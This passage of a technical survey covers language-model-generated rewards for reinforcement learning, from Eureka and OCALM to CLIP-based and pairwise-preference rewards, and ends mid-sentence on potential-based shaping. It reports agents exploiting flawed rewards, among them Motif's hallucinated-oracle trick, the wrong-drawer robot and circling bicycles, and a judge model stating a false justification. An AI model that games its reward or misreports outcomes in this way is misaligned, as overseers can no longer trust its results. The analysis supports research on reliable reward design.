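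Nguyen and colleagues also compared using a tutorial to propose actions with using it to choose among them. One copy of a model proposed three actions, and a second copy, the judge, chose one. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the success rate was 29.9 per cent when neither copy had the tutorial, 32.4 per cent when only the judge had it, and 40.5 per cent when only the proposer did. For Qwen3.8-27B, the corresponding figures were 56.8, 60.1 and 61.3 per cent.

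The tutorial was therefore more useful for proposing actions than for evaluating them, especially with the weaker model. Even a judge given the tutorial can choose only among the actions proposed to it. A text-derived reward has the same limitation early in training, because it cannot reinforce behaviour that the agent has never tried, but an agent trained with the reward can build on small successes over many episodes.

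### How much instructions help people

People also benefit from manuals. Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017) ran the Frostbite experiment that Huang and Barbu cite and reported it in *Human Learning in Atari*. In Frostbite, the player jumps between floating pieces of ice to build an igloo while avoiding animals. The researchers recruited people online who had never played the game and divided them into four groups.

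| Preparation | Participants | Average score in first game | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71 | 356 | 167 to 545 |
| None, with animals blurred on screen | 63 | 417 | 216 to 618 |
| Watched one good game | 72 | 1,144 | 683 to 1,605 |
| Read the original manual | 72 | 1,848 | 1,144 to 2,552 |

Readers scored about five times as much as people who started without help. They had also answered a short questionnaire to check that they understood the rules, which may have helped them remember what they read. Tsividis and colleagues say the manual mostly describes the game's goal and the objects' roles, which is much the same information that Read and Reward is designed to extract.

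The researchers estimate that reading the manual or watching a game helped about as much as five minutes of ordinary play. They compared only each person's first game, so the result shows an early advantage but not whether it lasted. Read and Reward also reports faster learning under normal scoring, but no higher final score.

Readers could use the manual so quickly because they could already see the objects and control a character on a screen. They also brought general knowledge to the game, but making the birds, fish, crabs and clams harder to recognise by blurring them made no significant difference, presumably because players still had to learn whether a bird, for example, was food or a threat.

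Other evidence suggests background knowledge matters more than this. MIT Technology Review (2018) reported that Rachit Dubey and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tested people on a game modelled on Montezuma's Revenge, without a manual or instructions. People struggled with versions in which they couldn't use their background knowledge, while machines learned them as before. The two findings are compatible because the blurred Frostbite screen still showed recognisable water, ice and igloos, so players could work out where it was safe to stand.

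## Can the model write the reward as a program?

Read and Reward penalises every contact with a ghost because it stores one number per object. If the language model writes the reward as a short program instead, the rule can include the exception:

```
if touching(player, ghost):
    if ghost.is_blue:
        reward = reward + 5
    else:
        reward = reward - 5
```

A program can also measure distances, such as how far the skier is from the nearest tree, and store information between steps. To reward each gate once instead of at every step, it keeps a list of the gates the skier has passed and adds the bonus only for new ones. The language model writes the program before training starts, so the agent can practise for millions of steps without calling the model again.

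### Text2Reward and Eureka

Robotics researchers developed this idea in 2023. In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a one-sentence goal, such as pushing a chair to a marked position, and Python classes listing what the program could look up, such as the positions of the robot and the chair. GPT-4 then wrote a reward function. If the code crashed, the system sent GPT-4 the error message, which reduced the share of faulty programs from 10 per cent to almost none.

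After an agent had trained on the reward, a user watched a video of the result and typed a correction without seeing the code. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to lie down but did so the wrong way up. The user described which way its body should face, and GPT-4 rewrote the reward. Even without corrections, agents trained on the generated rewards matched or beat agents trained on experts' rewards in 13 of 17 object-handling tasks.

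Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, automated the revisions. They gave GPT-4 a description of the task and the parts of the simulator's source code that define the robot's state and actions. The search then worked as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 different reward programs.
2. The system trains an agent on each program that runs.
3. It scores each trained agent with the task's true measure of success, such as running speed or the share of successful attempts.
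4. It sends GPT-4 the best program, with a record of how each term in the reward changed during training. GPT-4 writes 16 revised versions.
5. After five rounds, the system keeps the best program it has found.

The experimenters repeated this search five times for each task, producing up to 400 candidate programs per task. The resulting rewards beat experts' rewards on 83 per cent of 29 tasks, with an average improvement of 52 per cent. When GPT-4 received only the success scores rather than the record in the fourth step, the average result on one group of tasks fell by 28.6 per cent.

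The third step limits what Eureka shows about specifying an objective in words. The text described the task, but someone had already written the true measure of success as code, and the search kept the reward programs that helped an agent do well on it.

In one experiment, Ma and colleagues replaced the automatic feedback with a person's written comments on how a simulated humanoid ran. A large majority of 20 viewers preferred the resulting gait to the original, although it was slightly slower. The person had asked for a safer, steadier gait, which a measure of speed does not capture.

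### From a game description to a program

*OCALM* (Object-Centric Assessment with Language Models) presents the closest successor to Read and Reward on Atari. The system has no true measure to guide a search, and its program completely replaces the game score. If the program misrepresents the goal of the game, nothing else in the agent's reward corrects the error.

The language model, GPT-4 Turbo, receives a few sentences about the game and a list of object classes. For Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, the classes include Chicken and Car. Each object also keeps its previous position, so a program can tell which way it is moving. The model then answers three requests:

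1. Write functions for relations and events that might matter, such as two objects colliding.
2. Use these functions to write a reward function.
3. Adjust the amounts so that the reward stays between −1 and 1.

The text is much easier to use than a manual. The experimenters started from short descriptions in the games' software documentation and added missing facts. The Freeway text specifies which of the two chickens the player controls, where it starts and where it should go.

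OCAtari supplied the object states, so the experiment did not address the problem of recognising objects on the screen. The agent still had to play from images.

### The Freeway program, line by line

The finished program runs once per step:

1. It sets the reward to 0 and fixes four constants: 1 for reaching the top, 0.1 for progress, −1 for a collision and 160 for the height of the screen.
2. It picks out the chickens and the cars from the list of objects.
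3. It takes the leftmost chicken as the player's.
4. It checks whether the chicken's vertical position y, counted downwards from the top of the screen, is 0 or less. If so, it adds 1.
5. It adds 0.1 × (160 − y) / 160, which is 0.05 for a chicken at row 80.
6. It goes through the cars. If one overlaps the chicken, it subtracts 1 and stops checking, so two overlapping cars cost no more than one.
7. It cuts the total to between −1 and 1 and returns it.

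This is a reasonable reading of the game, but two lines are worth checking. One uses 160 as the screen height, but the Farama Foundation gives the Freeway image as 210 pixels high and 160 wide. The model got the wrong height from the experimenters' description. The mistake does little harm, because the reward still rises as the chicken climbs. A chicken at row 190 gets −0.019 instead of a small positive amount.

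The progress line is riskier because it rewards being near the top rather than getting closer to it. Suppose a crossing takes 60 steps and the progress line adds 0.05 per step on average. With the bonus at the end, the crossing earns 60 × 0.05 + 1 = 4. A chicken that waits just below the top for 60 steps, clear of the traffic, earns almost 60 × 0.1 = 6. The program can therefore reward waiting more than finishing, while the game gives a point only for a completed crossing. In practice, the agents still crossed about 32 times per game.

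### What the agents scored

The experimenters trained agents with PPO for 10 million frames, using either the generated program or the real game score as the reward. They also tested a direct version, in which the model wrote the reward in one go, without the relation functions or the rescaling step. The table gives the agents' real game scores, averaged over three runs.

| Game | Trained on the real score | Trained on the full program | Trained on the direct program | Random play |
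|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.8 | 32.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | 17.5 | 16.4 | −15.8 | −20.7 |
| Seaquest | 1,132 | 672 | 243 | 68 |
| Skiing | −23,921 | −28,578 | −30,000 | −17,098 |

Freeway is the clear success, since agents that never received the real score nearly matched those trained on it. In Seaquest, a submarine game, agents trained with the full program scored 59 per cent as much as those trained on the real score. *OCALM* calls this competitive, although a human player scores 20,182.

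The Pong figures conflict with the paper's text, which describes the full and direct versions as performing equivalently, although they are 32 points apart in the table. The text also describes the full version as falling short of the agents trained on the real score, but its 16.4 is close to their 17.5. A missing minus sign would explain both remarks, because −16.4 is close to the direct version's −15.8 and only a little better than random play.

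The Pong program gives another reason for doubt. It registers a point only when the ball is beyond the left or right edge of the image, which is 160 pixels wide. If the ball's recorded position never goes that far, the program gives no reward for winning a point. The only reward is then 0.1 for contact between the ball and either paddle, so the agent gets as much reward for the opponent's returns as for its own.

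In Skiing, every trained agent did worse than random play, including those trained on the real score. The full program has a fault that could encourage slow runs. Its gate test checks that two flags are level with each other and that the skier is horizontally between them, but not that the skier has reached them. A skier who lines up with a gate further down the slope therefore receives a reward of 0.5 at every step while both flags are on the screen, minus any penalties for nearby obstacles, and could keep receiving it by stopping there. A score of −28,578 means a time of about 286 seconds, including penalties, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

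### Does readable code let people catch mistakes?

*OCALM* presents readability as one of its method's main advantages, because an expert can inspect the program before training. The direct Freeway program, whose agents scored 0, is a good test of that claim. The paper attributes the score to a bug that stopped the program from identifying the player's chicken. If the program follows the wrong chicken, the agent's actions hardly affect the reward, so the agent has almost nothing to learn from.

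The published code suggests another cause. It selects a chicken in the left half of the screen, which seems right, and then adds dy / 160 to the reward, where dy appears to be the change in y since the previous frame. Because y gets smaller as the chicken climbs, moving up four rows adds −4/160. The next line is meant to penalise retreat, but it also applies when dy is negative and subtracts another 8/160, so the total for moving in the right direction is −0.075. Climbing 160 rows would lose 3 points, while reaching the top adds only 0.5. An agent that maximised this reward would stay at the bottom even if the program had found the right chicken.

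A reader can find this fault in a few minutes, which would be impossible if the reward were a neural network with millions of weights. The experimenters had the same code and needed to explain why their agent failed, but they did not mention the fault in their published diagnosis. The line looks correct to anyone who assumes that "up" means a larger y. Its comment describes it as a reward for moving upwards, which would mislead a reader who trusts it.

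The paper reports no test of how often people find such errors. The Skiing fault is harder to spot than a wrong sign because every line in the gate test is sensible and the error is a missing comparison. Running the program on a few hand-made positions would be a more reliable check. For example, a skier 50 rows above a gate should receive no reward for passing it, and a chicken that moves up should receive more than one that moves down.

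Code that looks odd can still be right. Ma and colleagues compared their generated rewards with experts' rewards for the same tasks and found that most were only weakly correlated. A few were negatively correlated yet produced much better agents than the experts' rewards did. A reviewer who rejected every program that differed from an expert's would have discarded some of the best ones. Watching the trained agent instead of reviewing the code avoids this problem, and the users in Text2Reward could do it without programming knowledge, but it requires training an agent first.

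### Searching, reusing and decomposing in 2026

More recent systems mostly try to improve on Eureka's search. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges the candidate programs in a tree, where each new program builds on an earlier one. The search divides its effort between branches that have scored well and branches it has hardly explored. To extend a branch, the language model might change the weights in a program, borrow parts from successful programs elsewhere in the tree, or deliberately try something different.

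The scores below use a scale where 0 is the result of training directly on the true measure of success and 1 is the result of training on an expert's reward. On seven robot tasks, with 80 candidate programs for each method, RF-Agent averaged 2.68 and Eureka 2.00 when both used GPT-4o. With the weaker GPT-4o mini, the averages were 1.70 and 0.63, so RF-Agent's better search made up for some of the model's weakness.

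*MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reuses parts of programs. It keeps a pool of reward terms, each for one aspect of the task, and builds every candidate reward as a weighted sum of terms from the pool. A term gains weight if the language model rates it as relevant and if its value rose along with the agent's performance in training. When no new version of the pool does well enough, the system returns to the previous version.

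With a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the system scored 25.2 per cent higher than RF-Agent on the same seven tasks. Almost all of that lead comes from one of them, Franka Cabinet. The expert's reward barely works on this task, so a good result counts as more than 13 times the expert's. Leaving it out and recalculating the averages from the published scores changes the order:

| System | Average over seven tasks | Average without Franka Cabinet |
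|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 2.14 | 1.64 |
| RF-Agent | 2.63 | 1.49 |
| MLREF | 3.29 | 1.56 |

On ten two-handed tasks, Liu and colleagues report average scores of 0.71 for their system, 0.66 for Eureka and 0.65 for RF-Agent, but their system came first on only two tasks. When a stronger model writes the code, the choice of search method seems to matter less than the headline percentages suggest.

*Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, 2026) reports a larger gain. Its system also reuses similar reward terms and tunes the numbers in each term separately. It scored 5.62 on nine robot tasks, compared with 2.66 for Eureka, and succeeded in 65.6 per cent of attempts at two-handed tasks, compared with Eureka's 55.3 per cent. But on the nine robot tasks, separate tuning was only 12.4 per cent better than tuning the whole reward at once, and reusing terms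 mainly saved training time. These effects are too small to explain a score twice as high as Eureka's.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, avoid the search. GPT-4o splits a task into subtasks, such as moving to an object and then grasping it, and writes a function Φ that measures progress through them. The reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

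r = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + bonus if the task is complete.

The progress terms are a form of potential-based shaping, so they do not change which policy is best. Agents succeeded almost every time on two difficult tasks, taking an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, while the comparison methods succeeded less than 15 per cent of the time.

The experimenters also tried giving Φ itself as a reward at every step, much as the Freeway program rewards height. The agents' reward kept rising during training, but their success rate rose at first and then fell. With the potential-based version, a Freeway chicken would gain nothing by waiting near the top. If Φ is 0.1 and γ is 0.99, each step of waiting gives a reward of 0.099 − 0.1 = −0.001.

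None of these four systems takes its objective from a manual or plays a video game. Three of them also need a true measure of success and many rounds of training. Trying 80 candidate rewards at 10 million frames per agent, as in the Atari experiments, would take 800 million frames, which is too many if the manual is supposed to reduce training.

All four also rely on a simulator that supplies exact state variables, such as the position of a robot's hand. Xie and colleagues wrote in 2023 that reward code "does not need to handle perception". When they moved their agents to a real robot arm, they had to estimate the objects' positions with a segmentation model and a depth camera. The agents had already finished training by then, so errors in those estimates could not change the reward.

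## Can a model judge the screen directly against the text?

Reward programs that work from object positions need a source for those positions. A vision-language model can work from the image itself, so several designs give it the screen and the text and turn its output into a reward. They base the reward on a similarity score, a choice between two observations, or a program that inspects the image, rather than on a separate detector and a rule about overlapping boxes.

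### Scoring an image against a sentence

The simplest design applies CLIP, which labelled boxes in the Skiing system, to the whole image. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, described a goal in one sentence, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". At each step they rewarded a simulated humanoid with

R(s) = u(s) · v(l) / (‖u(s)‖ × ‖v(l)‖),

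where u(s) is CLIP's vector for the image of state s, v(l) is its vector for the sentence l, and ‖ ‖ means the length of a vector. The Skiing system used the same cosine, but there CLIP only had to rank several words for one image. A reward compares many images with one sentence, so an irrelevant change in the background can also move the score.

To reduce this effect, the researchers added a baseline sentence that describes the scene without the goal, "a humanoid robot". Let b, g and s be the vectors for the baseline, the goal and the image, each scaled to length 1. The corrected reward is

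R = 1 − ½ ‖αp + (1 − α)s − g‖²,

where p is the point nearest to s on the line through b and g, and α is a number from 0 to 1 that sets the strength of the correction. With α = 0, this is the plain cosine. With α = 1, only the position along the line counts. If p lies a fraction t of the way from b to g, the reward is 1 − ½(1 − t)²‖g − b‖², which is highest at t = 1. A change of floor colour that moves s at right angles to the line then has no effect. Intermediate values of α usually worked best, perhaps because the line misses some of what matters.

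The humanoid learned five of eight poses with 100 per cent success: kneeling, sitting in a lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It put its hands on its hips in 64 per cent of runs, and never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg. CLIP probably couldn't tell crossed arms from ordinary standing because they look so similar, but standing on one leg may be impossible for a humanoid with round feet. These results used the plain cosine. The researchers tested the correction separately on kneeling, where it brought the reward closer to human labels.

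Agents learned to kneel only with the largest of four CLIP models, and had 0 per cent success with the other three. But the reward's agreement with human labels improved smoothly with model size, so it did little to predict how large a model training would need. Success also depended on the simulator's appearance. Kneeling succeeded in 36 per cent of runs with the original colours and camera, 91 per cent with more realistic textures, and 100 per cent with a better camera angle as well. Atari screens look even less like the photographs CLIP learned from than the simulator does.

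### Rewards for falling off a cliff

Many sentences in a manual do not describe what success looks like. "Avoid the ghosts" is a prohibition, and "eat an energy pill, then the ghosts" depends on order. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested similarity models on such cases in Montezuma's Revenge, the grid world Minigrid and the survival game Crafter. The tests took recordings that matched their instructions and broke the match by adding "do not", reversing the recording, swapping two steps or leaving one out. The models still gave high scores. Such a model might reward an agent for touching ghosts whether the manual recommends or forbids it.

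During training, the models rewarded agents across large areas of the games instead of only at the goals. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents earned rewards for falling off cliffs. The scores below compare two similarity rewards against no extra reward and against DEIR, a bonus for reaching unfamiliar observations.

| Extra reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
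| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Similarity, from the current frame | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| Similarity, from changes over time | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |

Both similarity rewards did worse than no extra reward in every game, though only slightly in Montezuma's Revenge. LEARN's language reward had sped up learning on short tasks in that game, but Huang and colleagues found that such gains did not carry over to the full game.

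### Why false payments can cost more than missed ones

Suppose a useful event takes 100 steps to reach and earns a reward of 1. If the judge misses half of these events, the average reward falls to 0.5, but nothing else is rewarded, so the agent still gains by pursuing the event. Suppose instead that the judge catches every real event but also gives a reward of 0.1 for a pointless movement that takes five steps. In 100 steps the agent can collect 20 false rewards totaling 2, twice the reward for the real event, so training leads it away from the goal.

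Huang and colleagues compared the two errors using artificial judges. One rewarded only real subgoals but missed some of them. The other rewarded every subgoal but also gave a one-time reward of 0.1 at a fraction of other locations. The false rewards lowered final scores more than the missed ones did. The comparison is uneven, because a tenth of the locations on a map is far more places than a tenth of the subgoals. But real games have the same imbalance, since at most moments the event described in the text is not happening.

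They also give a theoretical argument that treats the reward as an estimate of how close the agent is to its goal. Overestimates can raise the upper limit on how far the learned policy falls short of the best one, while underestimates leave that limit unchanged. This argument concerns the worst case, so it does not prove that every false reward does more harm than a missed one.

For penalties, detection errors have the opposite effect. A missed collision makes the agent's reward too high, as in the reckless skiing example, and a falsely reported one makes it too low.

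Huang and colleagues' remedy pays at most once for each instruction:

r = max(c − p, 0),

where c is 1 if the similarity passes a high threshold and 0 otherwise, and p is how often the judge reported that instruction as complete in the previous round of training. If the judge reported "climb the ladder" in 30 per cent of steps, the next report pays only 0.7. In Montezuma's Revenge, this raised the frame-based model's score from 0.142 to 0.162, and to 0.267 in combination with DEIR. In Crafter it lowered the score from 9.4 to 8.0.

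### Asking which of two screens is better

A model that gives inconsistent scores may still be able to tell which of two images is closer to a goal. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, built a reward from such choices:

1. The agent acts, and the system stores images of what happened.
2. The system picks random pairs of images. A vision-language model first describes how well each one meets the written goal, then chooses the better image or reports no clear difference. The system discards pairs without a choice.
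3. A smaller network, the reward model, learns to give each image a number that fits the choices.
4. The agent trains on those numbers, and the cycle repeats with new images.

If r(A) and r(B) are the numbers for two images, the reward model's probability that B is better is

P(B over A) = e^(r(B)) / (e^(r(A)) + e^(r(B))).

Training minimises the sum of −log P over the choices actually made. With r(A) = 0 and r(B) = 1, the probability of choosing B is 0.73. If the vision-language model chose B, the loss is 0.31. If it chose A, the loss is 1.31, and training raises r(A) and lowers r(B).

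On seven simulated tasks, having a vision-language model choose between two images worked better than using CLIP similarity or asking the same model for a score from 0 to 1. Agents trained on CLIP rewards solved only the easiest task, balancing a pole. When the robot had to open a drawer, most of the direct scores were probably 0, and the network trained on them learned to predict 0 everywhere. On six tasks, agents trained on the model's choices did at least as well as agents trained on choices made with the task's true reward. The model made more mistakes when the two images showed similar progress.

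The set-up avoided some of the difficulty of a game screen. Success had to be visible in a single image, and the agents' policies received exact state information. In three tasks the experimenters also made the robot invisible to focus the model on the object. Hiding the robot would not work for a rule about what it touches, and Read and Reward's rules all concern touching.

### Motif and the hallucinated oracle

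*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) used the same fitting formula with text instead of images. It used the dungeon game NetHack, which prints a message such as "The door opens." on 10 to 20 per cent of screens. The language model Llama 2 compared pairs of these messages, and a small network learned a reward from its choices. The game's messages therefore replaced the detector, and an event without a message could not produce a reward.

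To discourage repetition, the system divided each reward by N^β, where N is the number of times the message had appeared in the episode and β is an adjustable constant. It also set rewards below a threshold to zero. An agent trained only on this reward reached a higher game score than an agent trained on the score itself. However, the method relied on messages from recordings of agents that had already trained on the game score for up to a billion steps.

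In one task, the agent had to find the oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down. When Motif's reward was added to the task's own reward, agents succeeded in about 30 per cent of episodes, yet they almost never left the first level. They had learned to kill a yellow mold and eat its corpse, which causes hallucinations that make the game display monsters as other characters. If the agent left a nearby monster alone and survived, the monster could eventually appear as the oracle, and the task's check recorded a success.

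The false positive came from the task's own check, not from Llama 2. But agents trained on the task reward alone never found the trick, which requires surviving for thousands of turns, as Motif's reward had taught agents to do. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition" because the two rewards caused the problem only when combined. A reworded prompt with nearly the same meaning produced agents that went down the dungeon to look for the real oracle. That difference would have been hard to predict from reading the two prompts.

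### Programs that inspect the image

In *Code as Reward*, Venuto, Islam and colleagues (2024) showed GPT-4 an image of the start of a task and another of the finished task. GPT-4 inferred the goal, split it into subtasks, and wrote programs to find the relevant objects and check whether each subtask was complete. The task description therefore came from GPT-4, not from a manual.

In a grid world where the agent must fetch a key and open a door, the programs identify the agent as a red shape with three corners and the key as a yellow shape with more than four. They treat the key as picked up when the yellow shape disappears, and the door as open when its near-square outline becomes a narrower rectangle. With auxiliary rewards from these checks, agents solved a version of the task that they did not learn from the sparse reward alone.

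The system tested each program on two recordings of expert play and 100 of random play. Every subtask had to register as complete in the expert recordings and only rarely in the random ones, which caught many false positives. GPT-4 needed several attempts for most programs and failed 11 times on the one for a blue M-shaped block. But random play is a weak test of a reward. For example, a program may report that the agent has picked up the key when something else on the screen is hiding it. Random play may seldom cause this error, but an agent in training can learn to cause it for the reward.

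Colour and outline work well for simple graphics, but the programs handled shadows and overlapping objects poorly. Venuto and colleagues also mention a robot simulator where the robot is almost the same colour as the objects it handles.

### How accurate are recent judges?

Most recent measurements come from robotics. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 recordings of robots and found that none was reliable across tasks. In three simulated tasks, agents trained with more accurate reward models performed better (correlation 0.83).

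*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on a simpler question, whether a robot had succeeded, using 2,197 recorded attempts. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model judges correctly, so guessing scores 0.50. Models did well when success depended on which object had moved, but none scored above 0.60 on assembly tasks that depend on close contact between parts. Contact between Atari sprites is easier to see than a peg in a hole, but the Skiing detector also failed on contact.

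As with the coffee-machine sensor, false alarms can outnumber correct rewards when real successes are rare. If an untrained agent succeeds in 50 of 1,000 attempts, a judge that is right 77 per cent of the time on both successes and failures rewards about 39 successes and 219 failures, so only 15 per cent of the rewards go to real successes. Navasardyan and colleagues also examined errors by hand and found that the strongest open model tended to label doubtful cases as successes.

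A simple way to reduce false positives is to accept a success only when the model is confident. *VLAW* (2026), which trains robots with the help of a fairly small vision-language model, reports that the model's plain yes-or-no answers were too optimistic. Requiring the probability of "yes" to exceed 0.8 substantially reduced the false positives. Read and Reward, by contrast, did not take Macaw's confidence into account.

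Training models specifically to judge has had mixed results. Lee and colleagues trained their own model, which gave better results on a real robot than a leading general model but worse results than rewards from people. On FailBench, it scored 0.62, while the general model it was built from scored 0.68. All five specialist judges in that comparison scored below the models they were built from, though two did so only slightly. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) uses an unchanged vision-language model only to verify success, which avoids the large datasets that special training requires.

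### The wrong drawer

A judge can look accurate and improve the agent while teaching it a particular mistake. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from Robometer, a model built to judge robot videos. The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but there was also a 10.9-point rise in the share of attempts where the arm failed and opened the upper drawer further. When the reward came from the simulator's record of success, the two increases were 13.9 and 1.6 points.

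Before training, Robometer gave successful attempts an average of 0.64, wrong-drawer attempts 0.61 and all attempts 0.32. Under gentle training, an outcome becomes more common when

average reward for that outcome > average reward for all attempts.

Both outcomes passed this test, so both replaced attempts in which the robot achieved little. Robometer only had to rank the wrong drawer above doing almost nothing, not above the right drawer.

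The usual measure of accuracy hid the problem because most failures were easy to recognise. A random success scored higher than a random failure 85 per cent of the time, but higher than a random wrong-drawer attempt only 54 per cent of the time. In a related experiment, the success test from Robometer's published training recipe accepted 89 per cent of wrong-drawer attempts but only 73 per cent of real successes. The mistake also carried over to a physical robot, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3 to 24.2 per cent of trials.

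### What each judgement costs

A large model may be too slow to consult at every step. If each judgement took a second, an Atari experiment of 10 million frames, with four frames per step, would need 2.5 million judgements, which would take about 29 days. Even with CLIP, which is much smaller, Rocamonde and colleagues used four graphics processors to produce and score the images and one for learning. Other designs consult the large model less often.

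| Design | When the large model runs | What supplies the reward during play |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | On every image | CLIP |
| RL-VLM-F | In batches during training | A small fitted network |
| Motif | Before training | A small fitted network |
| Code as Reward | Before training | A program |
| RoboReward | Once per attempt | Nothing until the attempt ends |

Judging once per attempt is affordable, but it brings back the delayed reward that the manual was supposed to relieve.

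### Has the perception problem gone away?

Most of these designs now match the text to the screen inside the model, which makes errors harder to diagnose. In Skiing, Wu and colleagues could draw the detector's boxes on a frame and see that one box covered both the skier and a tree. A similarity score of 0.27 doesn't show what went wrong.

A model's written explanations of its judgments are not reliable. In one FailBench recording, a robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, and the bowl stays empty. Gemma-4-31B-it judged the attempt a success and wrote that the apple was clearly visible in the bowl. The model's reasoning was also longer on average when its answer was wrong.

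Some of the improvements bring back parts of the old detector. Navasardyan and colleagues had a model first mark the region needed to answer the question and then judge only that part of the image. This raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 0.773 to 0.797, correcting 223 wrong judgements but making 160 correct ones wrong. Luo and colleagues went further and used the simulator's exact object positions. After each attempt, they put every object the instruction didn't name back in its original place, redrew the images and had Robometer score them. Wrong-drawer failures rose only from 14 to 16 per cent, compared with 25 per cent under the ordinary Robometer reward.

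Code as Reward is the main exception, since a person can read how its programs identify a key. For the other designs, testing the judge on the agent's own mistakes may be more practical. Luo and colleagues recorded 120 to 512 attempts by the agent before training, sorted them by outcome, and checked whether the judge scored wrong-object failures above the attempts they would replace. In all nine of their studies, this check correctly predicted whether training would make the mistake more common, and they made seven of those predictions in advance.

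## What does the agent learn when the bonus is flawed, and can it be repaired?

Training makes an agent more likely to do whatever raises its total reward, so a bonus that the agent can collect repeatedly may be worth more than finishing the task. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm saw this problem in 1998 when they trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

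Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) illustrate the problem with a short row of states. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for every step forward, a step forward gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. Without discounting, it can eventually collect more than 100 by repeating this. If the designer also subtracts 3 for every step back, going forward and back gives a total of −2, the same as without the bonus.

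### A bonus that cannot change the best policy

The second version works because of a theorem that Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is usually higher for states closer to success. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the auxiliary reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

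Over an episode of T steps, the discounted sum of these rewards is

F₀ + γF₁ + γ²F₂ + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Everything in between cancels, because each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added. If the state that ends the episode has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. For example, with γ = 0.99, suppose an agent passes through states with potentials of 2, 3 and 5 before the episode ends:

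| Step | Change in potential | Auxiliary reward | Discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 3 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 3 to 5 | 1.95 | 1.93 |
| 3 | 5 to 0 | −5.00 | −4.90 |
| Total | | | −2.00 |

Any other run from the same starting state to the end of an episode also totals −2. The auxiliary reward therefore lowers every policy's return by the same amount, and the best policy doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy earn the highest return in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

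The auxiliary reward can still speed up learning because it arrives early. Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the best return the agent can achieve from each state. The best action then has a value of exactly 0 and every worse action has a negative value, so the agent can tell them apart after a single step. Designers seldom know that return, but they can estimate it. In one of the 1999 test tasks, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. The potential was

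Φ(s) = −t × (4.5 − n) / 5,

where n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the number of steps to the goal. With t = 30, the first flag raises the potential from −27 to −21. The 1999 paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reports that potentials of this kind can shorten learning substantially.

### Why a bonus for every contact is different

Under the potential-based form, two runs of the same length between the same two states always earn the same auxiliary total. With a fixed bonus for contact, two skiers can start and finish in the same positions after 20 steps but earn different totals because only one touched a flag. No choice of Φ can reproduce that difference, so the guarantee that comes with the potential-based form doesn't cover Read and Reward's bonus.

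With γ = 0.99, suppose an agent can collect a bonus of 1 now and again every 20 steps. If it continues indefinitely, the bonuses are worth

1 + 0.99²⁰ + 0.99⁴⁰ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.99²⁰) ≈ 5.5.

A final reward of 1 after 500 steps is worth 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.007. Repeating the bonus is therefore worth more than 800 times as much as finishing. The designer would have to cut the bonus to about 0.001 before finishing became the better choice.

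*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) tested a repeatable bonus on two small MiniGrid navigation tasks. The bonus rewarded the agent for getting closer to the goal but did not penalize it for moving away. Moving back and forth between two squares takes six actions, including turns. Repeating this indefinitely is worth about 2.0, while reaching the goal is worth at most 1. None of the 20 agents trained with this bonus learned either task.

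In one task, the agent has to cross a line of lava through a single opening. The table gives averages over ten runs for agents with the larger of two fields of view. The death figures cover the first 500,000 training steps.

| Auxiliary reward | Final success | Early episodes ending in lava |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 22.5% |
| Potential from straight-line distance | 61% | 53.3% |
| Potential from shortest safe path | 93% | 28.9% |
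| Repeatable bonus for getting closer | 0% | 7.7% |

A potential leaves the best policy unchanged but doesn't ensure that the agent finds it. The potential based on the safe path made learning faster, while the one based on straight-line distance made no clear difference to learning speed and led to many more early deaths.

The deaths occur because the formula rewards stepping into the lava. In this experiment, the potential rose from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, but it also had to be 0 in the lava because the lava ends the episode. For an agent halfway to the goal, stepping into the lava raises the straight-line potential from −0.5 to 0 and earns 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns only about 0.12. The auxiliary rewards even out over a whole episode and avoiding the lava remains best, but the agent needs experience to learn that.

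### Turning a manual's verdicts into a potential

The same construction can repair the rewards from a manual. Instead of paying w(e) whenever event e happens, the system can keep a count n(e) as part of the state and set
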